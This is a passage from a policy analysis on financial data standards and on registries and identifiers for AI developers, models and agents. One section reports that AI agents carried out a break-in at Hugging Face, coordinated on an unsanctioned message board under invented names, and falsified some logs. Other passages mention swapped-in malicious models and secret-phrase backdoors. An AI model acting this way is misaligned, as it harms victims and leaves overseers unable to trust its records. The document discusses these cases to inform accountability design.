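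Grody (2023) wrote in *Systemic Vulnerabilities Underscore the Need for a Data Standard* that no global systemically important bank was fully compliant in September 2023, more than seven years after that deadline, and called the effort "a stalled work in progress". Two months later, the Basel Committee published a new assessment of 31 large banks, which found that two complied with every principle and that no principle had been fully implemented at all 31.

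The usual explanation is old technology. Large banks have often grown through mergers and run many systems that record the same client differently. Replacing those systems is expensive and brings in no revenue. Supervisors are also partly to blame because for years they did little to punish banks that missed the deadline. The principles are also so broad that a supervisor needs a long examination to decide whether a bank's data are "accurate" enough, whereas testing a check digit takes a moment.

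### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT, is the most ambitious of these systems and the one with the clearest record of costs. It is a database of orders and trades in US shares and options. An investor's order may go from one broker to another and then to an exchange, and each gives it a different number. Each firm reports its own step, and the CAT links the steps with a common order code.

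Before this, regulators had to assemble the chain from separate sources, some of which had no fields in common, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). In 2012 the agency ordered the exchanges to build the CAT, and in 2016 it approved their plan. The exchanges declared it complete in July 2024.

| | Planned in 2016 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
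| Yearly operating cost | $55.8 million | Over $248 million (2025 budget); about $156 million (2026 budget) |
| Records per year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion (2024) |

The 2025 budget was more than four times the estimate, and the volume of data was more than ten times the plan. If the two counts of records are comparable, the cost per million records fell from about $3.80 to about $1.60. The planners seem to have misjudged the growth of the market more than the technology. The median daily number of options quotes, each of which had to be processed and stored, rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

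The division of responsibilities probably made the overrun worse. The SEC decided what the CAT had to do, the exchanges ran it through a company they set up, CAT LLC, and brokers were to pay much of the bill. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blames this arrangement for weak control over spending, though SIFMA represents the brokers and so has an interest in the matter. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's funding model. CAT LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) assigns two-thirds of the fees to brokers and a third to the exchanges but projects no revenue from either.

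The SEC has since reduced the requirements, many of which had been in place for years before anyone with the power to drop them asked whether they were worth the money. In March 2026 it allowed the exchanges to delete data more than three years old, process reports more slowly and stop collecting some items, and it approved a spending cap. RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) gives the agency's estimate of the savings as $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget, plus another $19 million to $24 million.

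### The dispute over investors' names

Under the original plan, the CAT would also have held investors' Social Security numbers, birth dates and account numbers, so that regulators could follow one person's trades through several brokers. Critics objected to the surveillance itself and to the risk that the data would be stolen. In *Government in the Dark*, SIFMA complained that the government was collecting personal information on all investors in US shares and listed options, whether or not they had broken any rules.

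The SEC gave way in stages, dropping the most sensitive items in 2020 and the names, addresses and birth years of American investors in February 2025. In January, its *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) made these changes permanent and allowed the exchanges to delete the data already collected. Regulators who want a name must now request it through an older system called "electronic blue sheets". Having to keep that system running undoes some of the benefit of a single database.

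The dispute continued after the names were removed, because the CAT still has codes that let regulators follow one customer's trading across markets. In July 2026 the SEC's inspector general was looking into leaked case files. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls* (Randall, 2026) reports that the American Securities Association, a trade group that has led the opposition, took the leak as proof that the remaining identifiers should go too. Better security would only partly settle the conflict, because the critics want to remove the same codes that let regulators join one person's records.

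Most recently, on November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the CAT from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it. Brokers and exchanges would report much the same data directly to the SEC or its designee, and Congress would pay for the system. The public can comment until January 25, 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Nasdaq, Cboe, Citadel and SIFMA supported funding by Congress when the SEC asked for views in April.

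The proposal may not save much by itself. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, credits it with cutting yearly costs by more than $100 million, but XBRL International, a data standards body, had already attributed a saving of that size to earlier SEC changes. Public funding would also expose the CAT to budget cuts by Congress in any year, and the OFR's experience suggests that a data office has few defenders between crises.

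### When the data helped

When European energy prices surged in 2022, energy companies suddenly had to post far more collateral on their derivatives. European Central Bank staff used EMIR reports to examine which companies faced these demands and how exposed their banks were. Ten years earlier, they would have had to ask the companies and banks one by one. They published the analysis that November, while the stress continued, in *Financial stability risks from energy derivatives markets*.

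A stronger case comes from 2009, before trade repositories were in general use. Berner and Judge (2019), in *The Data Standardization Challenge*, contrast it with the run on money market funds a few months earlier. When Lehman failed, one fund that held $785 million of Lehman's debt could no longer repay investors in full. Investors knew little about what the other funds held, and within days they withdrew $400 billion, or 20% of the total, from funds with similar kinds of assets. No other fund turned out to have the same problem.

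In May 2009 US regulators published stress test results for each of the largest banks, along with the method. They had asked every bank to estimate its losses under the same assumptions, so investors could compare the banks. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, later called the exercise "one of the critical turning points in the financial crisis". It is hard to tell how much the data helped, because the government had also promised capital to any bank that needed it.

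### Did more data bring more insight?

Grody, a longtime advocate of data standards, argues that systemic risk remains unsolved despite all this effort. He points to the failures of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, First Republic and Credit Suisse in 2023. In his view, regulators still rely on indirect measures, such as estimates of how quickly a bank would use up its capital, which show trouble late. He wants detailed transaction data that computers could add up across firms in real time.

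The failure of Silicon Valley Bank supports a harsher criticism than his, because its supervisors had the figures and did not act forcefully enough on them. The bank's accounts for 2022 showed about $15 billion of unrealized losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its entire equity. Anyone could read this weeks before the run in March 2023, and no new identifier or repository would have made it clearer.

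Berner (the OFR's first director) and Judge concede that regulators already have an overwhelming quantity of data and that more would not be enough. They argue that the problem is how reliable, well defined and properly understood the data are. They attribute the slow progress less to banks' influence over their regulators than to the kind of collective action problem that held back the LEI, which is worse when the costs come years before the benefits.

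The record fits their explanation in most cases. Poor definitions held down European matching rates, and missing coverage hid Archegos from US regulators. But the explanation is hard to refute, because after any failure one can almost always blame definitions, coverage or analysis. It would be more convincing if its supporters could name several failures that standardized data had helped prevent. Such cases are hard to find, because the public doesn't hear about a bank that a supervisor quietly keeps out of trouble.

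Governments seem to neglect analysis more than any other part of reporting. They made thousands of firms buy reporting systems, but the number of people employed to study the combined data stayed small, and in the United States it has just fallen by more than half. This suggests that governments should fund analysts for AI reporting before they add fields to the reporting form.

| Failure | Main cause | Design lesson |
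|---|---|---|
| Only 40% of EU swap reports matched in 2019 | Unclear rules on transaction codes; different ways of reporting the same trade | Define each field and decide who creates the identifier before reporting begins |
| No US regulator saw Archegos's total exposure | Reporting rules for share swaps came 11 years after the law | Cover the risky activity first, even if it is a small part of the market |
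| EU data on Archegos went unused until it failed | Nobody was looking for concentrated positions | Decide in advance which patterns should raise an alarm, and who will look |
| Two of 31 large banks met all the BCBS 239 principles in 2023 | Old systems, broad principles and weak enforcement | Make requirements testable and set penalties for missing them |
| The CAT's budget reached four times the estimate | Data volumes ten times the plan; nobody both set requirements and paid | Limit volume and review each requirement's cost regularly |
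| The CAT lost its data on investors' identities | It collected personal data on everyone | Leave out personal data unless a specific use requires it |
| The OFR lost over 60% of its posts | The Treasury controlled its budget | Protect the analysts' funding and independence in law |

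## Identifiers for AI developers, models and agents

European swap reports often failed to match because the two parties had not agreed on who would create the code for their trade. AI reporting would also raise the question of who creates the codes for the company, the model it releases, the system someone builds around the model, and the agent running at a given moment.

Aviation investigators use separate codes to identify the airline, the type of aircraft, the individual aircraft and the flight involved in an accident. If they knew only the airline, they could not warn other airlines that fly the same type. Similarly, an AI regulator with only a developer's legal entity identifier (LEI) could not tell which model was involved in an incident, because one developer may have dozens of models in use.

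| Level | What the code identifies | What requires a new code |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | A developer, software vendor or deployer | A new company |
| Model release | One fixed set of weights, the numbers that determine a model's output | Any change to the weights |
| System | A model with its instructions, settings and tools | A change to any of these |
| Agent instance | One run of a system for one user | Each new run |

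The LEI could identify companies with almost no changes, and a report on one incident might contain three LEIs, for the developer, the vendor and the deployer. Kech (2026), in *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity*, argues for adopting it now, because model identifiers are not yet in production and would not show who is accountable for an agent. Kech heads GLEIF, which oversees the LEI system, and so has an interest in its adoption, but the distinction between identifying a model and identifying who is accountable for an agent is sound. The main gap is private individuals, who publish many modified versions of open models and generally cannot get an LEI, so a registry would need another code for them.

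*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a model plus two layers of software. One layer turns the model's output into actions and feeds back the results, and the other gives the model access to tools and services. A model that can only draft an order poses different risks from the same model with permission to send it, even though their weights are identical. A regulator that compared incidents by model identifier alone would overlook these system-level differences and could blame the model for a fault in a tool.

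It is harder to decide when a changed system counts as a new one. *AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) proposes an identifier for AI systems that write scientific papers, and leaves this decision to the human operator. One operator might take a new identifier with every new frontier model, while another keeps the same one throughout. That may be tolerable for authorship, but it would make incident statistics unreliable, because an operator could escape a bad record by taking a new identifier. It would be safer to keep the identifier fixed and require a new version number whenever someone changes the system's model, instructions, tools or permissions.

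### Registry numbers, version names and hashes

An authority could identify a model release by a number from an official registry, by the vendor's own version name, or by a cryptographic hash of the weights. The hash function SHA-256, for example, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Anyone with the same file gets the same hash, but changing a single bit produces an unrelated one. A developer can report the hash while revealing practically nothing about the weights.

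Models change in several ways after release. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, compression stores the weights less precisely to save memory, and merging combines the weights of two or more models into one.

| What happens | Registry number | Version name | Hash of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone fine-tunes the model | New, if they register the result | Whatever they choose | Unrelated to the old one |
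| Someone compresses it | New or unchanged, depending on the rules | Often the old name with a suffix | Unrelated to the old one |
| Someone merges two models | New, with two parents | Usually new | Unrelated to either |
| A product routes questions among several models | One for each model | Often one for the whole product | One for each model |
| The developer silently updates it | Out of date until the developer reports the change | Often unchanged | New, but outsiders cannot compute it for a closed model |

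The hash is the most exact of the three, but it can change even when the model's behavior barely does. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The two versions may behave almost identically, but nobody could tell from their hashes that they are related. Even saving the same weights in a different file format changes the hash of the file, so a standard would have to specify which bytes to hash and in what order. A hash can also stay the same when the model's behavior changes. If someone stores the results of fine-tuning in a small separate file, called an adapter, the main file and its hash don't change, so the record needs a hash for each file.

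Version names are convenient, but their usefulness depends on the vendor's naming and documentation practices. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) noted that OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the model's system card, the document that describes its properties and safety tests. Vendors also often offer a general name that always points to their latest version. A deployer that records only this name cannot tell later which weights it was using. Routing requests between models within a single product causes a similar problem, and the only solution is for the system to log the model code with each answer.

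With a closed model, an authority must at first trust the hash that the developer reports. The hash still commits the developer, because an inspector who later obtains the weights can check whether they match it. But it does not prove which model was running on a given day. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who registers an agent with an approved model and then secretly swaps in a malicious one. No check detects the swap if the hash is only an entry in the agent's identity record.

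Ramil and colleagues propose to detect a swapped model from behavior, by comparing the agent's performance over time with that of the registered model. This can work, but it takes a fair amount of testing. If the registered model answers 90% of test questions correctly and its replacement 85%, an examiner would need about 470 questions to keep both false alarms and missed swaps to 5%. The examiner would still miss a replacement that misbehaves only when given a secret phrase. Secure hardware that reports which weights it has loaded would give stronger evidence, but Ramil and colleagues leave it out so that their scheme works on ordinary machines.

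The registry number seems the best main identifier, since it can stay the same through harmless changes such as a new file format. The registry record should list the model's hashes and every name under which vendors sell it.

### Lineage records

A lineage record identifies the model or models someone used to build a new one and describes how they did it. It shows how models are related, which their hashes do not. If a developer finds a dangerous flaw in a model, an authority can search for all of that model's registered descendants and warn the companies that run them. Because a merged model has several parents, the records form a network rather than a family tree.

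Today such records are voluntary and patchy. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) examined how existing software registries work. It found that some model descriptions on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, mention which model the new one was built from, but that these links are neither mandatory nor in a standard form. Registries for ordinary software packages, by contrast, have long required a machine-readable list of the other packages each one needs.

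Researchers can partly check what people declare about a model's lineage. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes methods for embedding a hidden pattern in a model's weights, and for inferring without one whether a model is a fine-tuned version of another. Lineage is harder to establish when a developer has trained a new model on an older one's answers, because the two need not share any weights. A lineage record should therefore also list models whose output went into the training data. This would cover some cases where separate models have inherited the same flaw, but not those where they learned it from the same web pages.

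### Identifying a running agent

A single system may run thousands of agents at once, each with its own instructions and history. One may malfunction, or an attacker may take it over, while the rest work normally. Chan and colleagues therefore proposed identifiers for instances, which correspond roughly to single conversations with a chatbot. Each identifier combines a code for the system with a code for the instance. A conversation keeps its code when a user reopens it, but if the user asks for a different answer and continues from there, the new branch gets a new code linked to the old one.

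The same links connect an agent to any agents it launches. In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, a user has an agent make scam phone calls, and the agent launches others through several AI companies. The telephone company records each calling agent's identifier. Investigators follow the links from the calling agents to the original agent, and from there to the user. Chan and colleagues admit that the police might manage without identifiers by tracing internet addresses, so the identifiers may only save time.

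No central office could register every run. Ramil and colleagues point out that people can copy and retire agents at machine speed, and propose codes that each agent's owner can create without a registrar. A simpler method, modeled on the transaction codes for swaps, would be for a company to number its agents by adding characters to its own LEI. No two companies would then produce the same code.

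An agent can give false information about its code or about what its owner has allowed it to do, so other parties need proof, which digital signatures can provide. The company that owns the agent creates a pair of linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. It uses the secret key to sign a short statement, for example that agent A7C41 may order up to €5,000 of chemicals until Friday. A supplier checks the statement with the published key, and the check fails if anyone has changed €5,000 to €50,000. The verifiable LEI (vLEI), a digital version of the LEI, is used to confirm that the key belongs to the company.

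A thief could still copy a valid statement and attach it to another agent. To prevent this, each agent needs its own secret key, which it uses to sign a fresh random number whenever a supplier asks. Many companies lack this level of control. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, report that software identities, such as service accounts and agents, outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1. They add that when one agent passes a task and its credentials to another, companies rarely verify the chain of delegation cryptographically or decide who is accountable for it.

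Logs connect the code to what the agent did. They should be stored where the agent cannot access them. Preferably, each party to a transaction should keep its own, so that an investigator can compare the company's log with the supplier's.

### How far the proposals have come

Agent identification is most advanced in payments, because merchants want to know before a sale whether an agent may spend someone's money. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard have been processing payments by agents in production since December 2025. It also proposes signed "mandate credentials" that would tie an agent's permissions to its company's LEI, but it only outlines pilot projects for them. It warns that companies will need to issue and revoke credentials constantly, perhaps on demand, which could be difficult if an outside issuer had to approve each one. Kech describes a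 working prototype from a 2025 hackathon that lets customers check during a call whether a voice agent represents the company it claims to.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still at an early stage of its work on agent identity. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asked basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has since published a summary of the comments, and the project was still open for feedback in late 2026. The first phase covers agents inside a company but not those from untrusted sources, which are the harder problem.

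Other efforts are smaller. AICID is an early test version with public profile pages. IETF's *AGTP Binding to the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI and vLEI)* would put the owner's LEI into each agent's identity record, but it is an individual's draft, not an adopted internet standard. Bengio and colleagues judged in November 2025 that it was too early to say whether agent identifiers would be practical at scale. That still seems right for uses other than payments.

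These projects mostly aim to establish whether an agent has permission to act. A regulator looking for systemic risk also needs to know which model the agent runs on, which a payment credential doesn't have to include.

### From a wrong order to the responsible company

The invented water utility from the first section, whose Tidestock agent ordered 2.4 liters of a chemical instead of 2,400, shows how the levels fit together. With all four levels in place, the record of the order would look like this:

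| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent instance | The utility's LEI followed by A7C41 |
| System | S-2290, version 14: Tidestock with its instructions, an ordering tool and a €5,000 limit |
| Operator and vendor | The LEIs of the utility and of the firm that sells Tidestock |
| Model release | M-0417, version 3.2, with the hash of its weights |
| Parent model | M-0417, version 3.1 |
| Developer | The developer's LEI |

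The supplier notices the tiny order and looks at the agent's code. The first 20 characters are the utility's LEI, so the supplier knows whom to call, and the valid signature makes an impostor unlikely. The utility looks up A7C41 in its log and finds it was a run of S-2290, version 14. The system record shows that version 14 has the same instructions and tools as version 13. Only the model changed, from release 3.1 to 3.2.

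The vendor repeats the order with both releases, and only 3.2 misreads the comma. The model record identifies the developer by its LEI, and the developer can now look for the fault. The vendor would also have had to consider a change in the ordering tool if it had lacked the system code, and it would not have known which earlier release to test without the parent model.

Suppose the firm that makes NoteWard, the hospital's product, had fine-tuned release 3.2 and registered the result as M-0533. A search for M-0417 would miss the hospital's report, but a search that included its descendants would find it.

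The record identifies three companies. The utility authorized the order, the vendor could have tested the new release before installing it, and the developer introduced the fault. The record does not settle which of them is liable, because that depends on their contracts and the law.

### What the Hugging Face attack showed about attribution

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had carried out a break-in from start to finish (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company could not identify the model behind it. In a statement quoted in Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*, it considered both a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed and an unrestricted open model. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own and ran on two of its models, one of them unreleased (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security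 Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research then examined the agents' records at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents signed their messages with invented names. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project. They didn't learn until their third visit that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to a later agent that had coordinated much of the work, not the similarly named one that had started the board.

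OpenAI's test launched the agents in this group, which then recruited one another, so records of which agent launched which would not have revealed the group's structure. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received assignments that traced back to the coordinator. An investigator would therefore also need a record of which agent instructed which.

Agents had also falsified some of the logs, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained such falsifications, all of them small. This is a strong reason to keep logs where agents cannot alter them.

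After these incidents, GovAI called for laws to require more reliable attribution of agents and to specify which data frontier developers must preserve. The data requirement may matter more in a case like this one, because an agent that breaks into a company is unlikely to identify itself. But if the developer has kept reliable records of each instance, it can compare them with the times and addresses in the victim's logs and tell within hours whether its own agents were involved.

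### Where identifiers fail

Stolen weights have the same hash as the original, so an authority that seizes a copy can recognize it. If the thief changes even one weight, the hash no longer matches, and investigators have to rely on hidden patterns and similarity tests instead. Even a perfect match identifies only the model's developer, not who is running it.

Identifiers are harder to apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A person who runs one on a private computer needs no deployer and may keep no logs, so no identifier scheme will cover someone determined to avoid it. Bengio and colleagues note that people share such models through channels ranging from Hugging Face to dark-web forums, and that many modified versions have had their safeguards removed.

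For systemic risk, however, businesses are the more important users. A hospital or a bank that runs an open model has an LEI and already reports to a supervisor. It can also compute the model's hash and compare it with the published one, which customers of a closed model cannot do. For smaller users, Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service like Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for any website to get a security certificate.

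Many agents will carry no identifier, and services cannot simply block them. According to a figure Kech cites, 53% of web activity in 2025 was automated, and much of that was ordinary software doing useful work. Chan and colleagues would let agents without identifiers use services, perhaps with a limit on their requests, and would require identifiers only for actions such as large financial transfers. This seems a reasonable compromise, though a bank can enforce such a rule much more easily than a discussion forum can. The rule would also give companies a reason to identify their agents even where no law requires it.

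The most serious objection is that identifiers could reduce the privacy of people who use agents. If a personal assistant shows the same identifier to a pharmacy, a bank and a newspaper, they can combine what they know about its owner, much as advertisers do with cookies. Chan and colleagues also worry that governments could force AI companies to reveal who an identifier belongs to, and that services could use identifiers to rank users and turn some away unfairly.

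One remedy is for the agent to show a different code to each service, while the company that runs it keeps the list connecting them. A court could order the company to disclose an entry, but the pharmacy and the bank could not match their records on their own. But services could no longer tell by themselves that the same faulty agent was causing problems for all of them. They would have to complain to the company and hope that it responded.

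Regulators can avoid much of the danger by not collecting instance codes routinely. To see that one model is failing in three sectors, they need only the model and system codes, which don't identify users. Instance codes can stay in the company's log until there is an incident to investigate.

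## Registries of developers and models

A model code, such as M-0417 in the invented misread-comma case, is useful only if the authority can look it up in a registry. New York began registering developers in November 2026, and EU rules provide for a list of powerful models and a separate database of high-risk systems. None of these links a company to its models and those models to the products others build on them.

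### What a registry's designers have to decide

The most important choice is what to list. A list of companies is short, changes slowly and tells officials whom to contact. A list of models lets them trace a fault to a particular release. A list of deployed systems shows where AI affects people, but it is by far the longest, because one model can be in thousands of products. New York City started such a list for its own agencies in 2019. Each entry gave the agency, the tool's name and purpose, and the date it came into use (McKernon, Glasser et al., *AI Model Registries*, 2024).

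Developers could be required to register a model when training starts, when their own staff begin to use it, or when customers get access. Early registration gives officials time to prepare, but the developer does not yet know what the model can do. Other industries register products early. In the US, drug makers must register a new drug before clinical trials, and pesticide makers must register a pesticide before manufacturing it.

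The designers also have to decide which facts to require, who may read them, how often companies must confirm them, and what happens to a company that doesn't register. These choices affect one another. The more sensitive the facts, the fewer people can safely read them, and a fact that changes every month will usually be out of date if companies confirm it only every two years.

### A 2024 proposal for registering models

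The most detailed design comes from McKernon, Glasser, Cheng and Hadfield, who want national governments to register frontier models. A developer would have to register a model that meets any of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 FLOP.
- Its training data contained at least 10^14 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
- It uses at least 10^12 parameters (weights) at a time when running.
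- Its training took at least 10^23 FLOP, and it specializes in a dangerous field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or has demonstrably made work in one easier.

They chose the figures to exclude every model released before January 2024 and include the next generation. They would have preferred to select models by dangerous capabilities, but considered the available tests too unreliable.

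| Subject | What the developer would report | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Legal and trade names, registration number, address, emergency contact | Major clients, revenue from the model |
| Model | Names of the family and each version, release date, whether it is still on sale, main purposes | A full list of possible uses |
| Size and training compute | Parameters and FLOP, including later training, to within 10% | |
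| Training data | Number of tokens, to within 5%, and types of data | Sources and copyright status |
| Design | General type of architecture, number of layers | Details that would let a rival copy it |
| Hardware | Total computing capacity, any cloud provider | Locations of data centers |
| Openness | Whether the weights, code and training data are public | |
| Safety | Security measures, results of any tests, monitoring after release | Tests it has not run |

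The list has two gaps that would make systemic risk harder to find. It includes neither a hash of the weights nor the names of parent models, so an authority could not search for models derived from a faulty one. Listing major clients is also optional, although their names would give a first indication of how many organizations depend on the model.

To save work, developers could register similar models as a family, much as US drug makers can register several strengths of one medicine together. A new version would need a full entry only if it took over 20% more compute to train than the family's largest model. Otherwise, the developer would just report its name. If the largest model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, for example, the threshold would be 2.4 × 10^26. The same 20% limit would apply to parameters, training data and scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. To discourage developers from putting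 all their models into one family, any rule that applied to one member would apply to all of them.

Version 3.2 of M-0417 was a minor update, so the registry would have required only its name. Officials could trace the comma error if the developer reported the name and date at release, but not if they first learned of the version at the next routine registry update.

McKernon and colleagues proposed that developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year. The US Commerce Department had proposed quarterly reports on frontier models in September 2024, but McKernon and colleagues thought that quarterly updates would burden developers without revealing much more. They also thought that entries updated only once a year would be out of date for months. Only approved officials would be able to read the entries, but anyone could check whether a particular model was registered.

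Enforcement depends on this public check. Businesses that use a frontier model would have to verify its registration or face a fine, just as US pharmacies must verify that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription. This requirement would start 6 to 12 months after the registry opened. Developers that failed to register would be fined a percentage of their annual turnover, because a fixed fine that could ruin a small laboratory would barely affect a large one. The proposal does not set the percentage, but it cites the EU's data protection law, under which fines can reach 4%.

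The duty on users is clever because purchasing departments would do work that otherwise needs many inspectors. It is harder to apply when the model is inside another product. The hospital in the comma example bought NoteWard and may never have heard of M-0417. NoteWard's vendor would have to do the check and guarantee the result in the sales contract.

### New York's register of companies

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and large frontier developers must register by then. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the state opened its online registration portal on November 10. The state did not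 name any company that had registered when the portal opened.

*Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), the registration section of the law, covers only the company. A developer must give its names, its main address and New York offices, three contacts and its major owners. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5%, or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded one lists only owners of 50% or more.

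The company does not have to name any of its models. It must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the reported information changes materially or it transfers ownership of a frontier model. Releasing a new model would not require an update, because it changes nothing on the form. If M-0417 appeared in three incident reports, the New York office would have a telephone number for every large developer, but its records would not show which one had developed the model.

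The office may be able to fix this without a new law, because the statute requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office". That seems to allow an added list of models, although a developer could argue that the legislature meant only the facts it listed. Officials could also compile a partial list from the transparency reports that developers must publish about their models. California requires identical reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

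Registered developers share the cost of the office. A company that fails to file, or to correct false information, can be fined $1,000 a day. For a company with a turnover of $500 million, that is $365,000 a year, or about 0.07% of turnover, while a fine of 4% would be $20 million. The attorney general can seek larger penalties for breaches such as prohibited false statements, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Reputation may matter more than the daily fine, because the office will publish the names of the companies that have filed.

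New York is still hiring staff for DIGIT, its new AI oversight office. The office got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On November 17, the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

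### The EU's two lists

The EU lists models and systems separately. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the test for high-impact capabilities or the developer learns that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the notice can come before training ends. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current. These rules have applied since August 2, 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

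The notifications show the Commission which developers have passed 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of New York's threshold, and with which models. They do not show who uses those models, or identify a smaller model that thousands of organizations rely on.

The database of high-risk systems is meant to show where AI makes or influences important decisions, such as who gets credit or a job. Vendors must register these systems before selling them. The rules for such uses were due to apply in August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to December 2, 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, will apply from August 2, 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the amendments, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. The standards bodies had missed deadlines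 in April and August 2025.

As adopted in 2024, the AI Act requires a vendor to enter its name and the system's name, purpose and status in the EU's database, but not the general-purpose model inside the system. As a result, nobody can link the database to the EU's list of models. An official who learned of a fault in a listed model could not search the database for the products that contain it.

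The database would also have missed most of the comma example. It would probably list Lendwright, because the Act counts credit scoring as high-risk, but it would not name Lendwright's model. NoteWard might be a medical device, which would come under the separate rules for products. Tidestock's ordering agent is probably not high-risk, since the amendments say that a system intended only for automation or efficiency is not a safety component.

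Even that entry might not reveal the update. A vendor must have a high-risk system reassessed after a "substantial modification". But for systems that keep learning after release, the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts changes that the vendor planned at the first assessment. A vendor might argue that routine model updates are planned changes too.

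### China's filing system

China announced its algorithm registry in 2021 and extended it in 2022 and 2023. According to McKernon and colleagues, as of 2024 it covered algorithms that generate content or that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Developers had to file within 10 days of publication, giving their name, the field of use and a self-assessment. McKernon and colleagues describe the registry's main purpose as managing AI's effect on public opinion and preventing social disruption.

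The registry let officials see which services reached the public and who was responsible for them. But it had to include a weak model with a large audience and could omit a much stronger one that stayed in a laboratory. The basic filing also did not show how much computing power went into a model.

| Registry | What it lists | When entry is due | What officials could learn | What they could not learn |
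|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal | Frontier models | Before public release | Developer, versions, size and test results | Which models developers use only internally; which products contain a model |
| New York | Large developers | By January 1, 2027; renewal every two years | Major owners and contacts | Which models each company has |
| EU model list | Models with systemic risk | Within two weeks of meeting the test | Who has trained the largest models | Who uses them; which smaller models are in wide use |
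| EU database | High-risk systems | Before sale, from December 2, 2027 | Vendor and purpose | Which model is inside |
| China, as of 2024 | Algorithms that affect the public | Within 10 days of publication | Provider and field of use | Training compute; which models stay internal |

### Models that never leave the company

Developers use many models that the public never sees. Only some of OpenAI's eight original GPT-3 models ever reached customers. McKernon and colleagues concede that a model can do harm before release, for example if its developer loses control of it during testing or someone steals its weights. They still chose release as the deadline for registration, because release exposes a model to far more people and because earlier oversight would need more government staff and more cooperation from developers.

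That was a reasonable compromise in 2024, but the events of July 2026 weaken the case for it. One of the two models behind the attack on Hugging Face was unreleased, so OpenAI would not yet have had to register it under the 2024 proposal. An investigator who searched the registry during the attack would not have found that model.

New York's law goes further in one respect by requiring large developers to register if they "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model, even if they never release it. They must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. These summaries could reveal that a company has a powerful internal model, but they do not replace a complete list of models.

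The revenue test leaves another gap, because a company with billions from investors but no product would not have to register. The RAISE Act 2.0, a bill two state lawmakers introduced in late October, would instead cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years. They would report every quarter how much of their AI research is automated, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). This spending test seems better, because a company can build a dangerous model before it earns anything.

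The EU's position on internal models is less clear. Developers' duties generally begin when they place a model on the EU market, but the AI Act's introductory text says models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

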